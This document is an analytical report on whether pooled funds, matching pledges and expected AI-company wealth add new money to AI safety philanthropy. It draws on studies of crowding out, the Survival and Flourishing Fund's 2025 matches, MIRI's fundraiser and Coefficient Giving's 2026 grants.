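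A British study with a stronger comparison found crowding in. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* (Andreoni 2019) describes research by Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith on more than 5,000 applications made between 2002 and 2005 for National Lottery grants of over £60,000. They compared changes in income at successful and unsuccessful charities. A panel had scored every application, and some charities won with lower scores than others that lost, so differences in quality are less likely to explain the result.

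Winning a grant raised a charity's total income, and the increase lasted well beyond the year of the award. The evidence of crowding in was strongest for charities with incomes below £1 million. Applicants usually sought money for a distinct new activity, so the grants may have displaced little because nobody else was funding that activity yet. Many AI safety groups are also small and apply for new projects, which makes this one of the more encouraging results for a fund that supports them.

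### Do big appeals raise total giving?

Donors can also shift money between causes when a campaign catches their attention. Scharf and colleagues could check this unusually well because their data showed where donors' other gifts went. The 2017 version of their paper uses 4.5 million donations from about 108,000 British people with accounts reserved for charitable giving. It examines six national appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), through which 13 large aid charities raise money together.

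Over the first five weeks of an appeal, donations to DEC and its members were 381% above their normal level. Over 20 weeks they were about 70% higher. Donations to other charities rose by 10% at first but were roughly unchanged over the 20 weeks, because donors had given sooner rather than given more. Total donations were almost 7% higher. If the disaster money had come entirely from other charities, donations to those charities would have fallen by 4.5% over the period, and the data are inconsistent with a fall that large. Donations to health charities, however, were about 5% lower.

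There are two reasons to be cautious about the 7%. Account holders can't take money back out, so part of the increase may be money they had already set aside for charity and gave sooner than they otherwise would have. They are also unusually generous, and just over half are in the top tenth of British donors. Still, serious regular givers are probably a better guide to philanthropic foundations than people who give a few pounds a year.

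Smith suggested in the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022) that an appeal might also remind people to give to other charities. The 2017 paper casts doubt on this, because the early increase for other charities appeared only among people who also gave to disaster relief. If reminders matter, they should matter much less to a foundation whose staff think about grants all year.

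*Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?* (Adena and Hager, 2025), a newer experiment, found more displacement. It randomly assigned almost 8,000 German postal codes to receive Facebook videos for Save the Children or no videos. The videos raised donations to Save the Children during the campaign and for five weeks afterwards, and the campaign more than paid for itself. But some of the money came at the expense of similar charities. A joint AI safety fund that mostly appeals to existing AI safety donors should expect at least some displacement.

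### Vaccines and climate aid

Gavi is a joint fund much larger than anything in AI safety. Governments and private donors fund it to supply vaccines to poorer countries, and it accounted for more than half of the vaccines bought in the 75 countries it supported. At first, countries qualified if national income was below $1,000 per person. A country just under the line should otherwise resemble one just over it, so a sudden difference in vaccination at the line is good evidence of Gavi's effect.

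*Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2019) found that Gavi's support had a small effect on vaccination rates for cheap vaccines that countries could already buy. Gavi sent enough hepatitis B vaccine for roughly 75% of infants, but vaccination rates rose by less than ten percentage points. Even a nine-point rise would mean only about one in eight doses protected an infant who would otherwise have gone without. The Center for Global Development concluded that Gavi's support had displaced these countries' own vaccine spending, even though Gavi sends vaccines rather than cash.

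*The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2014) found better results for newer and more expensive vaccines. Support for vaccines against rotavirus and Hib, a cause of meningitis, had large effects with little displacement, though the statistical evidence was less secure. Displacement was probably low because countries had been spending little on these vaccines. Both papers compare countries near the income line, so the poorest countries might have gained more even from the cheap vaccines.

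Broader studies of health aid are harder to interpret. *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* found that when more aid passed through governments' own budgets, governments spent less of their own money on health, and households paid less too. This association could have other causes. According to *Public financing, external assistance and household health payments*, Lu and colleagues had earlier found that governments partly offset health aid by cutting their own spending, but Ooms and colleagues contested this. The Gavi study is stronger evidence because the income line allows a much fairer comparison, but it covers a narrower case.

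In climate finance, a donor can also meet a pledge by changing what it counts. Carbon Brief's *UK climate aid to hit £11.6bn goal*, a journalists' analysis, recalculated British spending under the rules in force when the government made its pledge. Rule changes had added more than £1.3 billion since 2021, nearly a sixth of the spending to date. To reach the goal, spending had to rise by only 2% in the final year, compared with 78% under the original rules.

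This continued after the goal. Carbon Brief's *UK is halving its climate finance for developing countries* estimates that £1.7 billion of planned spending over the next three years, or about 28% of the total, wouldn't have counted under the old rules. Much of that is a fixed share of Britain's payments to development banks, which now counts automatically as climate finance. The money may help the climate, but if only the label changed, Britain would have paid it to the banks anyway.

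A stricter definition of additionality gives even lower figures. RNZ (2025) covered a report that put Australia's additional climate finance over five years at zero, because it counted only money added to the existing aid budget. The same report cited OECD analysis suggesting that almost half of what rich countries call public climate finance wasn't additional to their earlier aid. These results depend on using past aid as the baseline, which a country that would otherwise have cut its aid could dispute.

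Carbon Brief's method would be easy to copy for a joint AI fund. An auditor could record the fund's definition of AI safety at launch and apply it to every later grant, including grants a member has moved in from another programme. This would show how much of any increase came from a wider definition, but not what members would have given without the fund.

### Which findings carry over to AI safety?

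None of these studies covered AI safety funders or measured whether members of a joint fund cut their other grants after joining. The DEC study covers how the public responded to a joint appeal, and the Gavi study covers how the countries receiving aid responded. De Wit and colleagues note that research on how foundations, businesses and governments respond to one another is rare. Any figure for AI safety therefore has to come from studies of rather different donors.

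The laboratory experiments resemble a pooled fund because the "tax" comes out of the participants' own money, as a member's payment into a pool does, and they then choose how much to give directly. If members behaved like the participants, a $10 million pool would lead them to cut their direct grants by $6.4 million. The pool would add $3.6 million, an additionality rate of 36%, which is fairly close to the 29% in the earlier warm-glow example.

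The 36% average doesn't predict how much any particular member adds, though. A member that pays from a fixed AI safety budget adds nothing to the field that year, while one whose board approves extra money may add the full amount. Ten members giving equal amounts could average 36% because three or four brought new money and the rest brought almost none. Asking each member which budget it used would be more informative than applying an average from the literature.

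Displacement is probably greater when funders know what others have given. Most real-world studies find that ordinary donors react weakly to government grants, perhaps because they don't know about them. AI safety funders often know exactly what a group has received. Open Philanthropy's offer to the project with the $200,000 speculation grant was lower by the full $200,000, which is much closer to how Canada's foundations behaved than to how its individual donors did. Having few funders probably also increases displacement, because a funder that knows it is one of three likely supporters can predict the effect of cutting its grant.

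An AI safety group that wins a large grant from a joint fund may well skip its next application elsewhere, just as American charities cut back their appeals. But the funder that would have received the application still has its budget and can support another group, whereas a member of the public who isn't asked to donate may simply keep the money. Less fundraising by AI safety groups would therefore reduce additionality much more for the recipient than for the field.

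Joint funds may displace less giving when their donors are new to AI safety. These donors know less about the field, so a grant from an expert funder could reassure them, as government grants seem to reassure individual donors in Canada. One of OpenAI's reasons for joining the Alignment Project was the expert review of proposals, which fits this pattern. Coefficient has its own grantmakers and wouldn't learn as much from another funder's decision. So a fund whose members are all established AI safety funders will probably displace more giving than one that brings in companies or foundations from other fields.

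Displacement also depends on what the fund pays for. The lottery and Gavi studies both suggest that money displaces less when it supports something nobody else is funding. A joint fund that tops up well-known research groups is more like Gavi's support for hepatitis B vaccine, while one that starts work in a neglected area is more like its support for newer vaccines. However, a neglected area offers little protection against displacement if another funder was about to enter it, which is quite likely when budgets are growing as fast as they did in 2026.

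Temporary funds carry a further risk, because a funder that cuts its grant may not restore it later. *How does domestic HIV/AIDS financing respond to declines in development assistance*, by Haakenstad, Moses and colleagues, cites earlier evidence that governments don't necessarily fill the gap when health aid falls. Suppose a foundation gives a research group $2 million a year. A joint fund pays the group $2 million for one year, and the foundation moves its grant to something else. If the joint fund closes after that year and the foundation doesn't return, the group receives $2 million over two years instead of $4 million. For that group, the fund's additionality rate is (2 − 4) ÷ 2, or −100%.

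## Do matching and conditional pledges bring in new money?

Suppose a funder offers to match up to $1 million of other people's gifts to a research group, and the group raises enough to claim it all. The match adds money only if the funder would otherwise have given less, or if it moves other donors to give more. If the funder pays *M* with the match and would have paid *M*₀ without it, and other donors give *D* instead of *D*₀, the group's new money is

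(*M* − *M*₀) + (*D* − *D*₀)

The group can truthfully announce that it raised $2 million. But if the funder would have given its $1 million anyway and other donors would have given $900,000 without the match, the match added only $100,000. If the funder would otherwise have given nothing and other donors the same $900,000, the match added $1.1 million.

### How SFF's matching pledges work

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began offering matching pledges in place of some or all of a grant. These pledges made up $8.83 million of the $34.33 million it recommended that year and went to 29 recipients.

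Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) terms in *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, each applicant chooses a rate between 0.25 and 4, which is the number of dollars SFF's funder will pay for each outside dollar. The applicant also states how much it wants as an ordinary grant and how much outside money it hopes to have matched. The pledge is capped at the rate times that amount of outside money.

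In SFF's example, an institute asks for an ordinary grant of $35,000 and for a match of $2 for every $1 of outside gifts, up to $50,000 in gifts, so the matching pledge is capped at $100,000. If the S-process recommends $100,000 in total, the first $35,000 is unconditional and the other $65,000 is a matching pledge. If it recommends $250,000, the pledge reaches its $100,000 cap and the remaining $150,000 is unconditional.

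Outside gifts count if the recipient gets the money after SFF announces the pledge and before a deadline the recipient chose. They can come from individuals, foundations or companies, but not from SFF, the round's funders or anyone those funders pay. Recipients can claim part of a pledge if they are due at least $10,000 for the quarter. Modeling Cooperation, a small group that studies competition between AI developers, therefore had to raise $10,000 in a quarter before it could claim any of its $26,000. Unclaimed money goes back to Tallinn, according to someone who works part-time for SFF.

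A gift also counts if the donor had already promised it or had never heard of the match. This makes the rules much easier to administer, since nobody has to prove why a donor gave. It also means a recipient can claim its whole pledge even if the match influenced no one.

The table groups the 2025 pledges by rate and shows how much outside money recipients needed to claim them in full.

| SFF's payment per outside dollar | Recipients | Pledged | Outside gifts needed |
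|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 4 | $2,273,000 | $9,092,000 |
| $0.75 | 1 | $206,000 | $275,000 |
| $1 | 22 | $5,775,000 | $5,775,000 |
| $1.50 or $3 | 2 | $576,000 | $294,000 |
| Total | 29 | $8,830,000 | $15,436,000 |

The pledges can't be credited with the full $15.4 million of outside giving, because some of it might have come without them. Almost 60% of that sum belongs to the four recipients with the lowest rate, and some of them already had large funders. FAR.AI needed about $2.9 million to claim its $719,000, and has announced more than $30 million of commitments from several funders. If a tenth of that came from funders other than Tallinn and arrived before the deadline, FAR.AI could have claimed the full $719,000 without finding a new donor. Applicants can prevent this by excluding their regular funders from the match, but they don't have to.

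The S-process nevertheless rewards applicants for the outside money attached to a pledge. It estimates the value of each applicant's funding with and without those outside dollars, and multiplies the evaluators' valuations by the ratio of the two. If an applicant takes its whole grant as a pledge, claims all of it, and can use every dollar equally well, its multiplier is 2 at a rate of one SFF dollar per outside dollar. At a rate of 0.25, the multiplier is 5, because each SFF dollar comes with four outside dollars. The calculation discounts pledges that recipients aren't expected to claim in full, but SFF's outline doesn't mention a similar discount for outside gifts that would have arrived anyway. The calculation therefore probably favours groups that already expect money from other funders.

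### Did the match raise MIRI's income?

MIRI had the largest pledge. In December 2025 it ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. MIRI (2025) told donors that an SFF grant would match the first $1.6 million one for one. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.80 million and MIRI secured the full match.

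The match appears to be MIRI's entire SFF recommendation of $1,607,000, which included a speculation grant of $215,000. So without the match, SFF would probably have made an ordinary grant. The part-time SFF worker guessed that SFF would have given somewhat less, but not a lot less, if MIRI hadn't asked for a match. If SFF would have given $1.3 million and other donors $1.5 million without the match (both figures are invented), the match added about $300,000 from each, or $600,000 of the $3.4 million raised.

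The timing of the gifts is some evidence that the match influenced donors. MIRI received $515,000 before 25 December and $1.29 million from that day on, including $582,000 on the last day, and says that many donors rallied to secure the full match. But many charities receive a lot of money in late December because the US tax year is ending, and there was no comparison group of similar donors who hadn't heard about the match.

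Individual donors also had to guess whether their own gift would unlock any matching money. If a donor thinks there's a 60% chance that others will leave part of a one-for-one match unclaimed, a small gift brings in an expected 60 cents per dollar from the matcher. In mid-December that chance looked high, and one worried reader projected a total of only $368,000 from the early pace. Donors ended up giving about $195,000 more than the match required. MIRI would therefore have received the full match without any one gift smaller than that, though donors couldn't have known this at the time.

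Then in January an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. By MIRI's count, the remaining gap was about that size. If this donor would have filled a gap of any size, every dollar that MIRI raised in December, including the match, saved the donor a dollar and added nothing to MIRI's total. But the donor may well not have been willing to give $6 million. Shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, about three times what the fundraiser and the match had brought in together.

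### Tallinn's condition for Lightcone Commons

Tallinn's $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons had a different kind of condition. He would give it if other funders together contributed $10 million, and he didn't promise anything extra for contributions above that.

The tentative list in *Lightcone Commons* included about $14.3 million from other donors, so the condition was met with $4.3 million to spare. Only Moskovitz, with about $5 million, could have broken it by withdrawing alone, which would have left $9.3 million. The next largest donor, at $3 million or more, could have withdrawn without putting Tallinn's money at risk.

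It isn't clear that the condition changed anyone's gift. The list doesn't show who had committed before hearing about it. The Long-Term Future Fund was about to close, so its $2 million was probably going to AI safety regardless. Moskovitz also planned to give $10 million over the first year, depending on how well the first round went. The condition may have mainly affected Habryka, who had a strong reason to recruit other funders because $10 million depended on it.

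The condition also protected Tallinn from paying most of the shared costs, which is a sensible reason to set it even if it attracts no money. Lightcone splits those costs in proportion to each funder's budget, so if the others had brought only $2 million, Tallinn would have paid 83% of anything they all wanted. With at least $10 million from the others, he would pay no more than half, and on the tentative list he would pay 41%.

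If the condition had failed, Tallinn could have put the $10 million into SFF's round. In that case, most of it would still have gone to AI safety, and the condition would only have determined which evaluators helped allocate it.

SFF gives extra weight to matching pledges, but Habryka decided not to copy this. Applicants to Lightcone can still ask for a matching pledge, and evaluators judge whether it makes the grant more cost-effective. A commenter who had been through SFF with a matching pledge welcomed the decision, "since lots of the matching isn't really counterfactual". Leaving the judgment to evaluators seems better than a fixed multiplier, because an evaluator who knows that a group's main funder has already promised a grant can ignore the match.

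### When a recipient limits one donor's share

When a recipient limits the share of its income that can come from one donor, gifts from other people can allow that donor to give more. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match. How much more the donor can give depends on the limit.

Let *L* be the large donor's grant, *O* everyone else's gifts, and *s* the largest share that the recipient will accept from one donor. Then *L* can't exceed *s*(*L* + *O*), which rearranges to

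*L* ≤ *O* × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the large donor wants to give more than this, each extra dollar from elsewhere lets it give another *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) dollars. That is $1 if the limit is 50%, and $4 if it is 80%. It is less than $1 for grantees that want less than half of their money from one source, such as 67 cents at a limit of 40%.

A higher limit unlocks more money per outside dollar but stops mattering sooner. Suppose Good Ventures would like to give a group $2 million. It reaches that amount once others have given $2 million under a 50% limit, or $500,000 under an 80% limit. In both cases, outside gifts unlock $2 million in total, and further gifts unlock nothing.

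The same formula applies when an outside donor leaves. A group at an 80% limit that loses $100,000 from other donors must also turn down $400,000 from its main funder, so its budget falls by $500,000. Losing a small donor should therefore worry such a group much more than the loss of that donation alone would.

SFF's matching rates are equivalent to share limits. A funder that pays *r* dollars for each outside dollar provides *r* ÷ (1 + *r*) of the total, so a rate of 4 corresponds to a share of 80% and a rate of 0.25 to 20%. The main difference is that the recipient sets a share limit and has its own reasons for turning money down, so the large donor can't easily waive the limit when a fundraiser falls short. A matching funder sets its own condition and can waive it if it likes the group enough.

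Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors, though the money these attract may be new to the grantees but not to the field.

### What do experiments show?

The best-known experiment is Karlan and List (2007), *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, in which about 50,000 past donors to a US political nonprofit received fundraising letters. Some letters offered a match of $1, $2 or $3 for each dollar given, and the others didn't mention a match. Offering a match made people 22% more likely to give and raised donations per letter by 19%, from about 81 cents to 97 cents, excluding the matching money. The $2 and $3 matches worked no better than the $1 match.

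That is good evidence that a match can increase donations, but the increase is small compared with the cost of the match. On those figures, a funder matching one for one pays 97 cents per letter and attracts about 15 cents of extra giving. If the funder would have given its money anyway, only the 15 cents is new money.

In *Matched fundraising*, Huck and Rasul (2011) compared matching with announcing a large gift, an alternative that is probably more useful to a large funder. Their letters asked people who had attended the Bavarian State Opera to donate to a project for disadvantaged children. Some letters said that a donor had already given €60,000, and others said that this donor would match gifts.

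| What the letter said | Average gift, excluding any match |
|---|---|
| No mention of a large donor | €74 |
| A donor has already given €60,000 | €132 |
| The donor will add €0.50 per euro | €101 |
| The donor will add €1 per euro | €92 |

The share of people who gave hardly differed between the letters. People gave more under both matches than when the letter mentioned no donor, but much less than when it simply announced the gift. Part of the apparent benefit of a match may therefore come from the news that someone rich supports the project, which a funder can announce without attaching any condition. Rondeau and List (2008), in *Matching and challenge gifts to charity*, likewise found that announcing a large gift raised donations in an appeal for the Sierra Club of Canada, while a match did not.

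Later results for matching were weaker than the first. For *Small matches and charitable giving* (2011), Karlan, List and Shafir wrote to nearly 20,000 past donors and found only weak evidence that matches worked at all. Active supporters tended to respond well, but people who had stopped giving either did not respond or responded negatively. Matching may also reduce later giving. *Do subsidies increase charitable giving in the long run?* (Meier, 2007) reports an experiment with students at the University of Zurich in which a match raised contributions while it lasted, but fewer students gave after it ended.

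There has been less research on conditions that depend on how many other people give. In *Contingent Match Incentives Increase Donations*, Anik, Norton and Ariely (2014) offered donors a match that would apply only if enough others agreed to give regularly. A threshold of 75% worked best, apparently because donors took it as a sign that most people would join but still thought it achievable. Tallinn's $10 million threshold may have had both features, though it was aimed at a handful of funders who could ask each other whether they planned to give.

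These appeals mostly asked the public for modest sums, and a foundation deciding on a $2 million grant may respond quite differently. It can ask the matcher what would happen to the money if the foundation gave nothing, and it has more reason to care about the answer. The results are more relevant to MIRI's fundraiser. They suggest that SFF's recipients lose little by choosing a low rate, and that SFF should at least test announcing an unconditional grant before a fundraiser begins. Among applicants willing to accept a pledge, SFF could randomly choose some to get an ordinary grant instead, and compare how much each group raises. With about 30 recipients a year, it would need several rounds to learn much.

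### Are matches honest?

Critics of matching argue that it misleads donors. "Your gift will be doubled" suggests that the matcher will give the second dollar only if the donor gives the first. If the matcher would have paid the full amount anyway, the match gives the donor no extra influence. The donor may then have given more, or chosen a different charity, because of a false belief.

A matching condition can be real, and the matcher can state it openly. SFF publishes its rates, caps and deadlines, pays only for gifts it has verified, and lets unclaimed money return to Tallinn. By that standard, its matches are much more honest than one in which the charity gets the money whatever happens. However, SFF describes its pledges as non-binding, and a funder that takes money back from a group it favours can give it again in the next round. In MIRI's case, the SFF worker thought a failed fundraiser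 would more likely make SFF somewhat less keen to support the group.

Even a real condition doesn't necessarily double the good that a gift does. Count a dollar at MIRI as worth 1 and a dollar spent on Tallinn's next choice as worth *t*. If a donor's dollar has a chance *k* of unlocking another dollar, it does good worth

1 + *k*(1 − *t*)

If the dollar is certain to unlock the match and Tallinn's next choice is 80% as good as MIRI, the gift is worth 1.2 times as much as an unmatched dollar to MIRI. It is worth 2 times as much only if Tallinn would otherwise have done nothing useful with the money. A donor who thinks Tallinn's next choice is better than MIRI should prefer not to trigger the match.

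Charities could make their appeals more accurate just by adding a sentence about where unclaimed money goes. SFF could also publish how much recipients claimed of each 2025 pledge, since the last deadline passed on 30 September 2026. Pledges that expired partly unclaimed would be the clearest proof that the conditions were real.

Companies that match their employees' gifts raise fewer doubts of this kind, because the company would often have kept the money. Anthropic has offered early employees a three-to-one match, so a $1 million donation brings a charity $4 million. The extra $3 million is probably new to charity, unless Anthropic would have paid its staff more instead. It is harder to know whether the match also leads employees to give more. The match applies only to charities with US 501(c)(3) status, which excludes advocacy groups organised as 501(c)(4)s. An employee who thinks an advocacy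 group would use money twice as well as a research charity would still do more good by giving to the charity, because it receives four times as much.

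## What do funders do when much larger donors are expected?

A funder can cut a grant because another donor has already funded the project, or because it expects one to do so next year. Suppose a research group needs $1 million to expand, and a foundation sees a 60% chance that newly rich employees of AI companies will provide it next year. If a year's delay would reduce the project's value by a fifth, the foundation's grant adds only 52% of that value (1 − 0.6 × 0.8). Any other project more than 52% as good then looks like a better use of this year's money. If the foundation funds one of those projects instead and the employees never give, the expected gift will have displaced the foundation's grant without replacing it.

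The expectation of more money later can also make a grant more valuable today. A group that hires managers now may be able to use several times as much money well next year, while a group that hasn't prepared may have to turn it down. Funders who expect large new donors therefore have a reason to hold off on projects that can wait, but also to pay early for whatever would help the field use the new money.

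### How much money is coming?

Most of the expected money would come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and only Anthropic has listed on the stock market. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling September an "ill-advised moment to go public". On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also lowered the valuation it wants from private investors, from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because they had shown less interest than it expected.

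The table's figures for Anthropic come from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*, and its figure for the OpenAI Foundation comes from Olson (2026), *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. The share prices differ because the estimates date from different days.

| Money | Estimated value | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the shares of Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112B at $83 a share | A pledge they can revoke; most can't sell for up to a year |
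| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B at $87.64 | Anthropic has put in the shares but set no date for grants |
| Shares pledged by Anthropic's employees | $23B at about $95 | Most can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those shares | $53B at about $95 | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI | $130B | The Foundation owns the stake and has begun making grants |

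Anthropic's stock-market filing calls the co-founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give. The estimates also change greatly with company valuations. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the co-founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. Its value tripled in eight months, though no one promised a larger share. Over two trading days in November, a fall in Anthropic's share price took about $8 billion off the Public Benefit Fund, more than four times what Manifund expects its 13 AI safety funders to give in 2026. Olson's figure for the OpenAI Foundation implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI now wants, the foundation's same stake would be worth $325 billion.

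The Public Benefit Fund may add very little to AI safety. It is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so putting shares into it isn't yet a gift to anyone else. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests the fund might support workers who lose out from AI, make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay specific groups of people directly. Anthropic says it keeps its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in value, but a larger fund wouldn't necessarily have different priorities.

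Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave the best-known estimate of annual giving in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said new US philanthropy could reach "$40-ish billion" a year if both companies listed. The number comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. The model assumes that donors will spend 10% a year of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, or $37 billion. If they spent 5%, roughly the legal minimum for a US private foundation, the total would be $18.5 billion, and nobody has promised either amount.

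Still, even 5% of $37 billion would give AI safety an extra $1.85 billion a year, about as much as Manifund expects for the field in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the money available to a cause as the product of three uncertain numbers: what the assets are worth, what share of them goes to philanthropy soon, and what share of that goes to the cause. If each turns out to be half of what a funder expected, the cause gets an eighth of the expected money.

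### Should donors give before the money arrives?

Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, argued in December 2025 that donors should give sooner when they expect much larger donors to arrive. In his example, a charity will get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give all of it now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, or 9%. Next year it would raise the budget from $10 million to $10.1 million, or 1%.

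A 9% increase is nine times as good as a 1% increase if every percentage increase in the budget does the same amount of good. If the good done instead rises with the square root of the budget, the early $100,000 does about three times as much good as the late $100,000. And if the charity will find ten times as many equally good projects next year, giving early has no advantage. Kaufman's case depends on the claim that it won't find that many, because organisations take time to grow.

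Giving the whole gift now is the better bet as long as the chance of the new donors' $10 million is above about 10%. This assumes that every percentage increase does equal good, and that without the new donors the charity would get another $1 million from others next year. Splitting the gift is then slightly better if the new donors don't appear, but giving it all now is much better if they do.

The threshold is much higher if the charity's funding would fall sharply without the new donors. Suppose it would then get only $500,000 from others next year. The $100,000 a donor had kept back would add 20% to that reduced budget, so giving early is better only if the chance of the $10 million is above about 55%.

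A crash in AI share prices would probably hurt AI safety's current and future funders at the same time. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A donor whose savings don't depend on AI shares therefore has a reason to hold some money back as insurance, even if Kaufman is right about the most likely outcome.

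Events have so far supported Kaufman on one point. When Kaufman wrote, a prediction market gave June 2027 as the median date for Anthropic's listing, and investors were discussing a valuation of $300 billion. The company listed seven months earlier than the median date, at about five times that valuation.

But a listing doesn't require anyone to give. Many employees will probably put their shares in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying money out. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give modestly or not at all in the early years, partly because they're busy. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by Pollard, sees reasons for this group to give more urgently but thinks few technology executives have given away most of their wealth.

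The expected money may also go to causes other than AI safety. Canelakes lists three commitments by Anthropic itself: $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to place early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of that $400 million is mainly for AI safety. Gifts from Anthropic's employees may be quite different, since many employees have ties to AI safety.

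### What if a large funder has already moved its money forward?

Kaufman's example assumes that other donors do nothing to even out the tenfold jump in funding between the two years. But a large funder that expects the jump has a reason to spend more now and less later. If that shift brings the charity $5 million this year and $6 million next year, the donor's second $100,000 adds about 2% now or 1.7% later, so the choice of year hardly matters.

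The funder could also respond to the donor's gift itself. If the funder wants the charity to have equal budgets in both years, and the donor gives $100,000 this year, the funder can move $50,000 of its own money to next year. The charity then gets $50,000 more in each year, whichever year the donor chose. This is the same adjustment as between vaccination and air quality programmes, but between years.

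Coefficient Giving has at least partly done this. It cites the expected wave of donors as one reason for nearly tripling its spending on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, after doubling it in 2025. A dollar given in December 2025 was therefore nearly three times as large, relative to Coefficient's spending that year, as a dollar given in 2026. That supports Kaufman's advice to donors at the time, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they should hurry now, because another tripling in 2027 would have to start from $1 billion.

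Coefficient can't shift its spending freely, though. It says it is limited mainly by staff time. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers writes that when it hires one fewer person, millions of dollars usually sit unspent for another year. A donor who finds and checks a good project without Coefficient's help can still get money to it sooner.

### How have AI safety funders responded?

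Coefficient's plans changed quickly. In June 2026 it intended to grow by half that year and by another half in 2027, according to BusinessDay's *The money is changing. Africa's institutions should be ready for it*. By September it was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, about twice its 2025 total.

Much of the AI money is meant to help organisations grow before other donors arrive. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

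This makes outside money less useful, at least for now, to the groups that Coefficient has just funded generously. It also puts them at risk of a funding shortfall if the new donors don't come. Coefficient's grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is $68 million over three years and will roughly triple the group's capacity. Redwood Research's large grant covers only two years. When the grants end, both groups will need funding for much larger organisations, and Coefficient may not want to provide all of it again.

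Small funds are also planning for an expected influx of money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. EA Funds, which manages donation funds linked to effective altruism, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund and a new full-time team. The new fund usually gives less than $150,000, mostly to people starting something new. EA Funds argues that AI safety will soon have plenty of money but too few organisations able to use it, and that whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000.

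That reasoning has merit, since large funders tend to miss such small projects, and a project that succeeds gives later donors something to fund. But EA Funds made this argument while raising money, and the fund's budget is very small for its ambition. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for roughly 25 grants of the old average size. Even the $4 million that Manifund expects it to give in 2026 is 0.4% of what Coefficient plans to spend.

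Other donors have turned to politics, which much of the new money can't support. Anthropic says the shares in its Public Benefit Fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving, and its match for employees covers only charities. Good Ventures also avoids some policy work. Unrestricted money may therefore remain scarce even if charitable money becomes plentiful. Transformer found in March that Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns for four candidates. It also described an AI safety researcher who in 2025 gave $129,000, more than their income that year, to candidates and other political work on AI safety.

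It's hard to know how much of this is a response to expected wealth, since a donor who cares about an election has to give before it either way. Some new AI money does go to politics. Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

### What happened after the $1 billion grant to GiveWell?

The clearest public case of donors reacting to money that hasn't arrived comes from global health. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its grant to GiveWell for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total it had committed to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Coefficient called this a "one-off surge" and said it was mainly because it expected more money later from Good Ventures and other donors. It would rather fund strong programmes now than add to a much larger total in a few years.

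To spend that much, Coefficient halved its standard for global health grants. A dollar now has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, down from $2,000. Coefficient acknowledged that the future money might never come.

The grant changed the choice for GiveWell's other donors. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expected to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, so Coefficient alone could cover roughly the whole amount. Given this, Coefficient called it "perfectly rational", to some degree, for other donors to give elsewhere. But it advised them not to overreact, and argued that giving now would help GiveWell and the programmes it supports grow before the later money arrives.

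In the discussion that followed, some donors thought that people giving thousands of dollars should carry on as before, while people giving millions should build up other organisations that could use next year's money. A GiveWell employee objected that this treated GiveWell's budget as fixed. Earlier in the year, many people had assumed that GiveWell could use at most $500–600 million in 2026, but it had found more to fund once it expected more income. Sceptics replied that GiveWell had granted less than it received in several recent years.

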